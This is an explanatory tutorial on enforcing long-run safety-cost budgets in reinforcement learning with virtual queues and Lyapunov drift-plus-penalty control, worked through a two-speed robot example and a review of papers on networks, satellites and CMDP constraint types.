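# Long-run safety constraints on learning agents: Lyapunov and drift-plus-penalty control under uncertainty

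## Safety constraints on a learning agent and the functions used to enforce them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. At each time step t, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect as much reward as possible.

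A robot rewarded for driving faster will learn to drive faster, and sometimes it will hit something. Its designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, but would then have to guess the right penalty in advance. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning instead keeps a second signal, the safety cost. Here the cost c(t) is 1 if the action at step t turns out unsafe and 0 otherwise, though most of the theory also covers other bounded costs, such as damage or energy use. The designer sets a budget ε and requires the average of c(t) over many steps to be at most ε. This long-run constraint limits the average but not the cost of any single step.

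Lyapunov methods, which come from control theory and the study of communication networks, enforce such a constraint while the agent acts. They keep a running total of how far the agent has exceeded its budget, and they penalize risk more heavily as that total grows.

### A robot with two speeds

Suppose that before each step a robot sees whether the way ahead is clear (probability 0.8) or cluttered (probability 0.2), independently of earlier steps. Going fast earns a reward of 1, and is unsafe with probability 0.005 when the way is clear and 0.10 when it is cluttered. Going slow earns 0.4 and is never unsafe. The budget is ε = 0.01, or one unsafe action per hundred steps.

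A robot that always goes fast has an unsafe rate of 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.024, more than twice the budget. One that always goes slow is perfectly safe and earns 0.4 per step. To find the best policy in between, compare what risk buys in each state. Speeding up adds 0.6 to the reward either way, but on a clear step that comes to 120 units of reward per expected unsafe action, and on a cluttered step only 6. So the robot should spend its budget on clear steps first. Going fast on all of them uses 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 and leaves 0.006. Going fast on every cluttered step would use 0.02, so the robot can afford 30% of them. The resulting policy earns

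0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.916 per step,

and no policy within the budget has a higher long-run average. It needs a coin toss on cluttered steps. The best rule without one, fast when clear and slow when cluttered, earns 0.88 and leaves more than half the budget unspent.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the robot knows the probabilities. A learning agent usually does not.

### The constrained Markov decision process

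The robot's speed has no effect on whether the next step is clear. In most real problems actions do change what comes next, and the usual model for this is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each pair, and the probability of moving to each new state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs with limits on them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In its most common form the agent must

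maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d,

where r(t) is the reward, d is the limit, and E averages over the randomness of both the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Wachi and colleagues put the popularity of this form down to the constraint having the same mathematical shape as the objective. An algorithm can attach a price to the cost, add it to the reward, and work on a single sum.

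Discounting gives later unsafe actions less weight in a safety constraint. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe action at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, so an agent could behave badly later and still meet the limit. A long-run average weighs every step equally. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists a constraint on this average separately, as the mean-valued constraint.

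### From no unsafe action to a low average

"Safe" can mean several things in a CMDP, and an agent that satisfies one meaning can badly fail another. These five run roughly from strict to loose, with T for the number of steps in a run:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| No unsafe action at any step | P[c(t) = 0] = 1 for every t |
| Low probability at every step | P[c(t) = 1] ≤ ε for every t |
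| Total within the budget on every run | P[c(1) + … + c(T) ≤ εT] = 1 |
| Expected total within the budget | E[c(1) + … + c(T)] ≤ εT |
| Long-run average within the budget | E[c(1) + … + c(T)] / T settles at or below ε as T grows |

Under the first requirement the robot can never go fast, because even a clear path carries a risk of 1 in 200. It earns 0.4, less than half of what it could earn under the long-run budget. Designers accept a lower reward like this where a single mistake may be impossible to recover from. Wachi and colleagues give planetary exploration and medical treatment as examples.

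A limit on the probability at every step is milder. If it applies after the robot has looked ahead, the robot may go fast on every clear step and on one cluttered step in ten, since 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. This earns 0.892 rather than 0.916, because a clear step uses only half of its allowance and the other half cannot carry over to a cluttered step. The survey by Wachi and colleagues instead defines the per-step limit as an average over the states the agent might be in. The 30% policy meets that limit, because every step carries a risk of exactly 0.01 before the robot looks.

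Some budgets have to hold on every run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out, where a good average over many trips doesn't help a driver stranded on one. Suppose the robot has a budget of ten unsafe actions in a run of 1,000 steps. The 30% policy produces ten on average, but exceeds ten in about 42% of runs. To stay within the budget every time, the robot must count its unsafe actions and go slow for the rest of the run after the tenth. With this stopping rule added, the 30% policy earns about 0.85 per step. A rule that made the robot more cautious as the budget ran down would do somewhat better.

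Neither this requirement nor the per-step limit implies the other. The 30% policy meets the per-step limit in the averaged sense but still overruns on many runs. A robot that goes fast everywhere until its tenth unsafe action, and slow from then on, never overruns but starts out above the per-step limit, at 0.024 per step.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how limiting damage in every episode differs from limiting expected damage. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage may never exceed five units, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, which requires keeping track of the damage so far. The state never changes, so a policy based on the state alone can guarantee staying within the limit only by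 going right immediately. If the limit applies only to expected damage, the agent can go left with probability 5/6 each time and needs no memory. It still earns five units on average, but one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in three ends with more than five units. In the paper's simulations, damage varied widely between episodes under policies that limited only expected damage, while the policy that tracked damage caused exactly five units in every episode.

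The long-run average is the loosest of the five constraints because no finite initial period affects it. The robot could go fast everywhere for its first 1,000 steps, take about 24 unsafe actions, and then follow the 30% policy forever, and its long-run average would still be 0.01. A long-run guarantee is therefore much more useful with a bound on how far the total can exceed the budget by a given step.

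None of the last three requirements makes an accident-free run likely. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that requiring an agent to stay within a safe set for a whole run with at least some chosen probability is not equivalent to limiting its expected cost. At one unsafe action per hundred steps, the robot's chance of completing 1,000 steps without any is about 0.00004. A tight enough limit on expected cost can still make an accident-free run likely, because the probability of at least one unsafe action is never larger than the expected number of them. Limiting the expected total to 0.01 over 1,000 steps keeps that probability to at most 1%, but this limit is a thousand times smaller than the robot's. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, similarly warn that many CMDP algorithms limit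 expected cost without guaranteeing that any particular trajectory stays in the safe region.

Some forms of constraint can be converted into one another. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on total cost becomes a limit on the cost of each step if the agent tracks its remaining budget. Without discounting, the remaining budget is the original budget minus the cost so far, and the total stays within the original budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds what remains at that moment. The per-step limit therefore varies with the costs the agent has already incurred.

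Algorithms also differ in when the constraint starts to apply. Wachi and colleagues divide them into those that guarantee safety during training and those that guarantee it only once learning has converged. Methods with expected-cost constraints typically belong to the latter group, and Castellano and colleagues object that such methods may commit an unbounded number of violations before they converge. This hardly matters for a robot that learns in simulation, but one that learns among people should have its mistakes counted against its budget from the first step.

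### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, assigns a nonnegative number to each state of a system to measure how far the system is from where it should be. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, one such function is the ball's total energy minus the energy it would have at rest at the bottom. Friction keeps reducing this energy, so we can tell without calculating the ball's path that it must come to rest at the bottom.

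As Kushwaha and Biron set out the conditions, the function L is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and it does not increase as the system moves. Non-increase alone shows only that things get no worse by this measure. To show that the system actually approaches the desired state takes a further argument or a stronger condition. For a system that moves in steps, the stronger condition reads

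L(next state) − L(current state) ≤ −(an amount that grows with the distance from the desired state).

Where chance plays a part, the expected change in one step takes the place of the actual change. This expected change is the drift.

Control theorists apply the function L to the agent's own physical state. In a standard test problem, a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright. L is a quadratic function of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, and a controller that shrinks L at each step brings the pole back to vertical. The earliest use in reinforcement learning that Kushwaha and Biron found is from 2002, when Perkins and Barto had an agent learn when to switch between controllers that each already had a Lyapunov guarantee. Such a function restricts where the agent can go, and checking that it decreases requires some knowledge of how the agent moves.

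The other use applies the Lyapunov function to a virtual queue, Z(t), which is a counter kept in software that rises when cost exceeds the budget, falls when cost is below it, and never drops under zero. The function is half the queue's square, ½Z(t)². The agent has to keep the accumulated overspend small, but nothing physical has to return to a resting point. It can compute the overspend from observed costs without a model of its surroundings. Only this second use is useful for the two-speed robot, because the robot's actions do not influence which state it meets next.

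The queue version grew out of work on radio networks, which have actual queues of data packets. Tassiulas and Ephremides (1992), in *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, studied networks in which packets wait at each node and only certain groups of links can transmit at the same time. They found a scheduling policy that keeps the queues stable at every combination of arrival rates for which any other policy could do so. It gives priority to the links with the largest backlogs and does not require the arrival rates as input. In Lyapunov terms, it reduces the sum of the squared queue lengths as much as it can at each step.

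Network engineers cared about power and throughput as well as stable queues. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Power Allocation and Routing for Satellite and Wireless Networks*, Neely (2003) added a weighted performance term to the drift, which is the origin of the drift-plus-penalty rule. *Energy optimal control for time varying wireless networks* (Neely, 2005) gave an algorithm that brings average power as close to the minimum as desired without knowledge of traffic rates or channel statistics. Delay grows in inverse proportion to the remaining gap between average power and the minimum.

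The same paper studies how to maximize throughput subject to limits on peak and average power, which is very close to the robot's problem. Throughput corresponds to reward, power to safety cost, and the average-power limit to the budget. Because the average-power limit has no physical queue of packets, the controller keeps a virtual queue for it. Neely's book *Stochastic Network Optimization with Application to Communication and Queueing Systems* (2010) extends the technique to time averages in random systems generally, and the rate of unsafe actions is one such average.

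## How a virtual queue turns per-step costs into a long-run constraint

The agent updates its virtual queue after every step:

Z(t+1) = max(Z(t) + c(t) − ε, 0).

Z(t) is the value of the queue just before step t, with the steps numbered from 0. Each step adds its cost c(t) and subtracts the budget ε. With the robot's budget of 0.01, an unsafe action raises the queue by 0.99 and a safe one lowers it by 0.01, so the robot needs 99 safe steps to work off one unsafe action. Suppose it starts with an empty queue and has bad luck at steps 2 and 7:

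| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost c(t) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue afterwards, Z(t+1) | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.92 |

The queue cannot drop below zero, so the first two safe steps do not offset later unsafe actions. This makes the queue stricter than the long-run constraint itself. A robot that goes slow for 1,000 steps and then fast for 700 takes 16.8 unsafe actions on average, just under its budget of 17 for the whole run. Its queue still ends at about 10, because the slow steps do not offset any of the growth during the fast ones.

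If the queue starts at zero, its value at any step is the largest amount by which total cost exceeds the budget over any stretch of steps ending there. In the table, the largest excess is 1.92, from step 2 to step 9, when there are two unsafe actions against a budget of 0.08.

### Summing the update

The larger of a number and zero is at least the number itself, so the update implies

Z(t+1) ≥ Z(t) + c(t) − ε, or c(t) ≤ ε + Z(t+1) − Z(t).

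Now add this up over steps 0 to T − 1. Every queue value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Dividing by T leaves

[c(0) + … + c(T−1)] / T ≤ ε + [Z(T) − Z(0)] / T.

For the ten steps in the table, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.01 + 0.192 = 0.202. The 0.002 difference is the budget the robot lost at steps 0 and 1.

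This inequality holds for any sequence of costs, without a probability model, even if the agent is still learning or its surroundings change without warning. The software only has to record each cost correctly.

The sum can also start at any later step. If the queue never exceeds 10, no stretch of 1,000 steps can contain more than 20 unsafe actions, because the budget allows ten and the queue allows at most ten more. A robot can enforce this ceiling by going slow whenever its queue is above 9.01, since slow steps are never unsafe. If its designer also starts the queue at 10, the right side of the inequality never exceeds ε, so the total cost stays within the budget at every point in the run. The robot then has to go slow for the first 99 steps.

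### How fast the queue may grow

Without a fixed ceiling, the long-run constraint still holds as long as the queue grows more slowly than time. A queue is mean-rate stable if

E[Z(T)] / T → 0 as T grows.

If the queue starts at zero, taking expectations of the summed inequality bounds the expected average cost over T steps by ε + E[Z(T)]/T. If E[Z(T)]/T goes to zero as T grows, the long-run expected average cost is at most ε, as the constraint requires.

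A robot that always goes fast fails this test. Its unsafe rate of 0.024 exceeds the budget by 0.014, so its queue grows by about that much per step forever. The 30% policy passes. Its unsafe rate equals the budget, so its queue has no steady upward trend, although random fluctuations still make it grow roughly with the square root of time. The expected queue is about 8 after 10,000 steps and about 80 after a million. Dividing by the number of steps gives 0.0008 and 0.00008.

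So a mean-rate stable queue can still grow without limit. *Stability and Capacity Regions or Discrete Time Queueing Networks* (2010) ranks mean-rate stability as the weakest of four definitions of stability, because it does not limit how often the queue is large. The strongest, strong stability, requires the expected queue, averaged over time, to stay finite, and the 30% policy fails that requirement.

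The robot can meet the budget by going fast on only 20% of cluttered steps. Its unsafe rate then falls to 0.008, its queue settles at an average of about 2, and its reward drops from 0.916 to 0.904 per step. The margin of 0.002 between the unsafe rate and the budget is called slack.

### In expectation or on every run

Mean-rate stability describes only expected values. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (Luo and Pappas, 2024) uses a virtual queue to limit how often a sensor transmits. The sensor watches several changing sources and can send one packet per step over an unreliable channel to a remote receiver. The receiver acts on its latest estimate of each source, and some wrong estimates do more harm than others. In the paper's numerical example, the penalty for an error is 10 or 30, depending on which state the receiver mistakes for which. The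 sensor should keep these penalties low while transmitting on at most a fraction F of steps. Here c(t) is 1 when the sensor transmits, and F is the budget.

Their queue subtracts the budget before adding the cost:

Z(t+1) = max(Z(t) − F, 0) + c(t).

A transmission when the queue is empty therefore raises it to 1 instead of 1 − F. The new value is still at least Z(t) + c(t) − F, so the summed inequality holds.

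Luo and Pappas state that if this queue is mean-rate stable, the sensor meets its constraint "with probability 1". Their proof shows only that the expected transmission rate is within the budget, because they take expectations of the summed inequality and the original constraint is itself a limit on an expected average. The proof does not establish whether any particular run stays within the budget.

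Mean-rate stability alone does not guarantee that the long-run average in a single run meets the constraint. For example, a sensor might divide time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. With probability 1/n, it transmits at every step of the nth block; otherwise, it stays silent for the whole block. Each block's outcome is independent of the others. The sensor's expected transmission rate falls toward zero, and its queue is mean-rate stable. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the sensor is certain to transmit throughout infinitely many blocks. At the end of each of those blocks, it has transmitted on at least half of all steps so far.

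The rule that Luo and Pappas propose keeps to the budget F on every run, though for a different reason from the one in their proof. The sensor transmits only if the expected reduction in error cost, multiplied by a weight V, is at least as large as the queue. In their example V is 100 and no single transmission can reduce the error cost by more than 30, so the sensor does not transmit when the queue is above 3,000. The queue therefore never exceeds 3,001, and the transmission rate over T steps is at most F + 3,001/T on every run. This bound is loose, since the extra term takes about 300,000 steps to fall to 0.01.

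When a queue has no hard upper limit, a bound on its drift can still ensure that the long-run constraint holds. *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (Neely, 2010) shows that for squared-queue Lyapunov functions, the usual drift condition and a mild condition on fourth moments together imply all the major forms of stability. Bounds previously proved for expected averages then also hold for the actual averages with probability 1.

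### From a limit on every step to an average

If the probability of an unsafe action is at most ε at every step, the average is at most ε too. The queue enforces only the average, so the probability can exceed ε at some steps if it is low enough at others.

The robot's best policy takes a 10% risk of an unsafe action on 30% of cluttered steps, ten times the budgeted rate. These risky steps are 6% of all steps but produce 60% of the unsafe actions. If the clutter is people, they are nearby on a fifth of the steps and bear the risk of 60% of the accidents.

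Sun, He and colleagues (2026) make this exchange deliberately in *Safety-Aware AoI Scheduling for LEO Satellite-Assisted Autonomous Driving*. They simulate convoys of self-driving vehicles on remote highways, where each convoy's lead vehicle depends on a satellite link for updates. Collision alerts count as too old to be safe after 100 milliseconds, convoy control data after 200 milliseconds and maps after one second. The scheduler may exceed these limits 1%, 5% and 20% of the time, respectively.

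Sun and colleagues used time averages instead of limiting the probability at every moment. Such a limit would normally require the long-run distribution of the information's age, which is hard to work out when the link keeps switching between satellites. For collision alerts, every switch would also violate the stricter limit, because it interrupts the link for about 225 milliseconds, more than twice the permitted age. These switches happen about every 15 seconds.

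The scheduler makes its decisions once a second, but counting outages in whole seconds would round a 225-millisecond outage down to zero. Sun and colleagues therefore divide each second into 50 ticks of 20 milliseconds and update the queue at every tick, with a cost of 1 whenever the information is too old. An outage lasts about 11 ticks and an alert may be at most five ticks old, so each outage produces six or seven unsafe ticks. The 1% budget allows 7.5 unsafe ticks per 15 seconds. Most of the budget is used around switches, when a collision alert cannot get through at all, and the quiet seconds in between offset those unsafe ticks in the long-run average.

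Their theorem is the result derived above, that if the queue is stable, the long-run fraction of unsafe ticks is within the budget. They call the condition strong stability but define it as mean-rate stability. They also assume that some policy has slack and that long-run averages exist, but the summed inequality requires neither assumption. One inequality in their proof is reversed. They write that over a second the queue changes by at most the number of unsafe ticks minus the budget, but because the queue cannot fall below zero, it changes by at least that amount. The theorem still holds, because summing the update directly gives the same bound.

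Whether a given scheduler keeps the queue stable is a separate question, and the evidence here comes from simulation. Sun and colleagues trained a scheduler by reinforcement learning, with the queue values among its inputs. Averaged over three random seeds, collision alerts were too old on 0.99% of ticks, against 4.1% to 5.5% for six other schedulers. Those six had no queues to enforce these budgets, so a more informative comparison is the new scheduler without its queues, where the rate rose to 4.6%. The margin is thin, however, since the full scheduler's rate was 1.00% in the comparison with and without queues, and 1.97% when the satellite changed every five seconds.

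### Several constraints and exact targets

The driving scheduler keeps a separate queue for each kind of message, so fresh maps cannot make up for stale collision alerts. *Max Weight Learning Algorithms with Application to Scheduling in Unknown Environments* (Neely, 2009) gives the general version, with one queue per constraint. The Lyapunov function is half the sum of the squared queue lengths. Each queue has its own summed inequality, and every constraint holds if every queue is mean-rate stable.

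Separate queues can also restore some of the protection that averaging loses. Suppose the robot keeps one queue for clear steps and another for cluttered steps, each with a budget of 0.01 per step of its kind, and updates only the queue for the kind of step it observes. Low risk on clear steps can then no longer offset high risk on cluttered ones. The robot may go fast on only 10% of cluttered steps, and its reward falls to 0.892, the same as under a limit on the risk at every step after it has looked ahead. This works well with two situations, but with thousands, many queues would receive too few observations to be of much use.

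Some requirements set an exact target instead of an upper limit. For these Neely removes the floor at zero, so that the queue can go negative. If x(t) is the quantity of interest and b is its target, the update is

Z(t+1) = Z(t) + x(t) − b.

Summing now shows that the average of x differs from b by exactly [Z(T) − Z(0)]/T. The average reaches its target if E[|Z(T)|]/T goes to zero. The absolute value is needed because a large negative queue violates the constraint as much as a large positive one. Neely uses these signed queues to optimize a curved function of an average. At each step the controller picks a stand-in value from an allowed range, and the queue forces the stand-in to have the same average as the real quantity.

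### Tasks of different lengths

A budget may apply per unit of time while the agent decides task by task. If a delivery robot has one accident on a ten-minute trip and none on a 990-minute trip, its accident rate is one per 1,000 minutes. Averaging the rates of the two trips would instead give one per 20 minutes.

*Adaptive Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* (Neely, 2024) scales the budget for each task with the task's length. For a device with a limit on average power, each task raises the queue by the energy it uses and lowers it by the power limit times its duration. Summing these changes over tasks then bounds total energy divided by total time. A limit on average quality per task needs no adjustment for duration, and the device can keep a separate queue for it.

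This can change which option looks cheap. Neely (2026), in *Adaptive Utility Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems*, gives an example with three ways of processing a task:

| Option | Duration | Energy | Change in queue at a power limit of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 5.1 | 0.3 | −0.006 |
| Algorithm 2 | 10.2 | 0.7 | +0.088 |
| Algorithm 3 | 2.7 | 0.2 | +0.038 |

With a limit of 0.06, chosen here for illustration, only algorithm 1 lowers the queue. Algorithm 3 uses the least energy per task but finishes so quickly that its power is the highest of the three.

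### Queues with a cap

After a long bad period, an ordinary queue can be so large that the agent has to stay cautious for a very long time. Neely's 2024 paper caps the queue at a maximum M, so any update that would take it above M sets it to M instead. With a cap of 10, the robot can empty its queue in 1,000 safe steps, whatever happened before.

The drawback is that the queue no longer registers all of the overspend. When it is already at the cap, another unsafe action leaves it where it was. In the robot's terms, Neely's guarantee for any T consecutive steps becomes

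average cost ≤ ε + M/T + (1 − ε) × (fraction of steps that start with the queue above M − (1 − ε)).

The last term comes from capping the queue, and it quickly dominates the bound when the budget is small. Over 10,000 steps with M = 10, the second term is only 0.001. But if the queue is close to its cap on 1% of steps, the last term adds 0.0099, and the bound is about 0.021, twice the budget. A robot that always goes fast would keep its queue near the cap almost permanently, making the bound close to 1 and therefore too loose to be useful.

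The extra term in Neely's bound counts every step on which the queue is near its cap, M, but the queue omits cost only when an update would have taken it past M. If the robot always goes slow once its queue is above 9.01, this never happens, and the original inequality holds without the extra term.

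## How drift-plus-penalty control chooses each action

A ceiling on the queue keeps the robot within its budget but doesn't make it use that budget well. Suppose the robot goes fast everywhere while its queue is at most 9.01, and slow everywhere above that. It then goes fast on about 42% of both clear and cluttered steps and earns 0.65 per step. The 30% policy earns 0.916 per step with the same long-run rate of unsafe actions. To close this gap, the robot has to weigh the reward from each risk against how far it is already over budget, which drift-plus-penalty control does at every step.

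### Bounding the drift

The square of max(x, 0) is never larger than x², so squaring the queue update gives

Z(t+1)² ≤ Z(t)² + 2Z(t)(c(t) − ε) + (c(t) − ε)².

Moving Z(t)² to the left and halving everything leaves the one-step change in the Lyapunov function:

½Z(t+1)² − ½Z(t)² ≤ ½(c(t) − ε)² + Z(t)(c(t) − ε).

At step 7 of the ten-step table above, an unsafe action raised the queue from 0.95 to 1.94. Half the square of the queue rose by 1.43, which equals the right side, 0.49 + 0.94. The two sides differ only when the update would make the queue negative and it is set to zero instead.

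The drift is the expected value of this change. Let B be a constant that the expected value of ½(c(t) − ε)² never exceeds. If an action is unsafe with probability p, that expected value is ½[p(1 − 2ε) + ε²]. No policy gives the robot an unsafe rate above 0.024 per step, so it can use B = ½(0.024 × 0.98 + 0.0001), or about 0.012. A designer who knew only that costs are 0 or 1 would have to use 0.49. With B in place,

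drift ≤ B + Z(t) × (expected cost − ε).

If the queue is large, any action whose expected cost is below the budget makes the drift negative.

### Adding the lost reward

A robot that minimized this bound alone would go slow whenever its queue was above zero. Drift-plus-penalty control therefore adds a penalty for lost reward, which is the best reward available in the current state minus the reward of the chosen action. For the robot, going fast loses nothing and going slow loses 0.6. Adding V times the lost reward to both sides gives

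drift + V × lost reward ≤ B + V × lost reward + Z(t) × (expected cost − ε).

The robot's choice affects neither B nor Z(t) × ε on the right. It therefore picks the action that minimizes

V × lost reward + Z(t) × expected cost.

On a cluttered step, this sum is 0.10 × Z(t) for going fast and 0.6V for going slow, so the robot goes fast only while its queue is below 6V. On a clear step, the sum for going fast drops to 0.005 × Z(t) and the sum for going slow is still 0.6V, so the robot goes fast while its queue is below 120V.

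This rule minimizes an upper bound on the drift, because it ignores the action's effect on ½(c(t) − ε)². Including that effect would lower both thresholds by 0.49, which makes little difference unless V is small.

While the queue is below 6V, the robot goes fast everywhere and the queue rises by 0.014 per step on average. Between 6V and 120V, the robot goes fast only on clear steps, and the queue falls by 0.006 per step on average. The queue therefore settles around 6V, and it spends 30% of the time below that level because the rises and falls must balance (0.3 × 0.014 = 0.7 × 0.006). So the robot goes fast on 30% of cluttered steps, as it would under the best policy. It does this without choosing at random and without using the fraction of steps that are cluttered, which is one fifth.

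The method needs the reward and the probability of an unsafe action for each choice in the current state, a requirement the next section drops. *When Semantic Communication Meets Queueing* (2026) uses an estimate of this probability. A transmitter sends images one at a time and picks a setting N for each. A larger N takes longer but makes the receiver less likely to get the meaning wrong. The transmitter weighs delay against its queue times the estimated probability of an error, then updates the queue based on whether an error occurred. Errors therefore count against the budget even when the estimate is wrong. For example, if the robot put the risk in clutter at 5% instead of the true 10%, its threshold there would be 12V instead of 6V. Its queue would settle at that higher level, and it would still go fast on 30% of cluttered steps.

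### Why the reward comes within B/V of the best

The proof compares the robot with the best policy that depends on the current state but not on the queue, which here is the 30% policy. That policy's expected lost reward is ℓ* = 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, explains why this is a fair benchmark. Whatever has happened so far, some policy without memory could match both the controller's expected reward and its expected cost on the next step. The same holds for averages over time, because a policy without memory can mix its options at random. So a controller cannot beat the benchmark in the long run by remembering the past.

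Now suppose that the queue stands at Z(t) and the robot considers using the 30% policy for one step. Its own rule gives the smallest possible value of V × lost reward + Z(t) × expected cost in every state. Averaged over clear and cluttered steps, that value is therefore no larger than under the 30% policy, whose expected cost is ε:

V × expected lost reward + Z(t) × expected cost ≤ Vℓ* + Z(t)ε.

Substituting this into the drift bound cancels the queue:

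drift + V × expected lost reward ≤ B + Vℓ*.

Summing over T steps makes the intermediate values of the Lyapunov function cancel, as they did for the queue itself. What remains of the drift is E[½Z(T)²] − ½Z(0)². Dropping E[½Z(T)²], which is never negative, and dividing by VT gives

average expected lost reward ≤ ℓ* + B/V + Z(0)²/(2VT).

If the queue starts empty, the last term is zero, so after any number of steps the expected average reward is within B/V of the best possible. For the robot, the gap is at most about 0.012 when V = 1 and 0.00012 when V = 100.

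The proof only requires that the 30% policy exist; the robot never runs it and doesn't have to know what it is. Such a policy exists, at least to any desired accuracy, whenever the constraint can be met.

The proof relies on independence between steps when it sets the 30% policy's expected cost to ε regardless of the queue. If clutter came in long stretches, a high queue would suggest that the robot was still in one. The 30% policy's expected cost would then be 0.03, three times the budget, and the queue would no longer cancel. The proof also requires that the robot's actions not affect later states. Otherwise, an action that looked best for one step might lead the robot somewhere worse, a problem that later sections discuss.

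The other requirements are milder. B is finite as long as the expected squared cost is bounded, even if the costs themselves are not. In Neely's model, the controller sees the exact cost of each option before choosing. The robot knows only the probability of an unsafe action, but the proof still works with expected costs because the outcome depends only on the current state and action. The minimization does not have to be exact either. *Stability and Probability 1 Convergence for Queueing Networks via Lyapunov Optimization* (Neely, 2012) shows that a controller that comes within C of the minimum at every step has a gap of at most (B + C)/V.

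### How large the queue becomes

To bound the average queue, the proof uses a different comparison policy, one with slack. Suppose that some policy has an expected cost of ε − δ and an expected lost reward of ℓ′. Then

drift + V × expected lost reward ≤ B + Vℓ′ − δZ(t).

The new last term pulls the queue down more strongly the larger it is. If the queue starts empty, summing and rearranging gives

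average expected queue ≤ [B + V(ℓ′ − average expected lost reward)]/δ.

A robot that goes fast only on clear steps has an unsafe rate of 0.004, so δ = 0.006, and it loses 0.12 reward per step. Because lost reward is never negative, the average queue is at most 20V + 2. But a robot that meets the budget must lose at least 0.084 per step in the long run, and using this minimum instead of zero tightens the bound to 6V + 2. The actual long-run average queue is about 6V + 0.4.

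Increasing V therefore tightens the bound on the reward gap, which is of order 1/V, but lengthens the average queue, which is of order V.

If no policy has slack, this bound on the queue does not apply, but the long-run constraint still holds. The drift is at most B + Vℓ*, by the comparison with the 30% policy, so if the queue starts empty, E[½Z(T)²] is at most (B + Vℓ*)T after T steps. The expected queue is then at most √(2(B + Vℓ*)T), which grows more slowly than T, so the queue is mean-rate stable.

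The robot's safety guarantee holds on every run, as with the fixed ceiling in the previous section. The robot always goes slow once its queue reaches 120V, so its unsafe rate over T steps is at most ε + (120V + 0.99)/T, even if clutter comes in stretches or becomes more common. Only the reward guarantee depends on the steps being independent. If going slow also carried some risk, there would be no such ceiling.

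### The early excess and how to remove it

Starting from an empty queue, the robot goes fast everywhere until the queue reaches 6V. It therefore begins by exceeding its budget at the highest possible rate, and for longer the larger V is:

| V | Upper limit on the reward gap | Queue level at which the rise stops | Steps to reach it | Unsafe actions by then | Budget by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
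| 1 | 0.012 | 6 | 430 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 60 | 4,300 | 103 | 43 |
| 100 | 0.00012 | 600 | 43,000 | 1,030 | 430 |

The robot never makes up for this excess, so the queue and the total overspend both stay near 6V from then on. A fixed excess doesn't affect the long-run average, but the average overspend takes about 6,000 steps to fall to 0.001 per step at V = 1, and about 600,000 at V = 100.

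The reward gaps in the table are upper limits, and this robot's actual gaps are much smaller. At V = 1 the queue almost never falls from 6 back to zero, so the robot leaves almost none of its budget unused. Its long-run reward already equals 0.916 to four decimal places. Raising V to 100 would not noticeably increase the reward, but it would cause about 600 more unsafe actions than budgeted before the queue settled.

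The remedy is to start the queue at its long-run level. The average cost over T steps is at most ε + [Z(T) − Z(0)]/T, so if the robot starts at Z(0) = 6V and its queue stays near that level, its average cost can exceed the budget only slightly. It behaves like the 30% policy from the beginning. In the long run, its expected total number of unsafe actions settles less than half an action above the budget, whether V is 1 or 100.

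*Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization* (Huang and Neely, 2009) shows why this works beyond the example. Under the squared-queue rule, the queues in a network tend to move towards a fixed point, and the probability of finding them far from it falls exponentially with distance. The robot's queue is within 3 of 6V on about 99% of steps, and this spread is no wider when V is 100. Engineers can therefore subtract most of the fixed level without changing the controller's decisions.

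Networks use placeholders in queues to shorten delays. *Energy-Efficient Online Scheduling for Wireless Powered Mobile Edge Computing Networks* (2026) fills part of each device's data queue with placeholder bits that represent no real data. The controller's decisions depend only on the queue's length, so they stay the same while fewer real bits have to wait. A safety queue holds no data, so its placeholder amount instead replaces unsafe actions that the robot would otherwise have needed to take to build up the queue.

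If the queue starts at 6V, the reward bound has an extra term Z(0)²/(2VT) = 18V/T. This term matters only if the queue ends the run much lower than it began, because the proof dropped E[½Z(T)²] to obtain the bound. The robot's actual loss is the extra reward it would have earned by overspending early. At V = 1, this is about 36 units in total, from 430 steps with a reward of 1 instead of 0.916.

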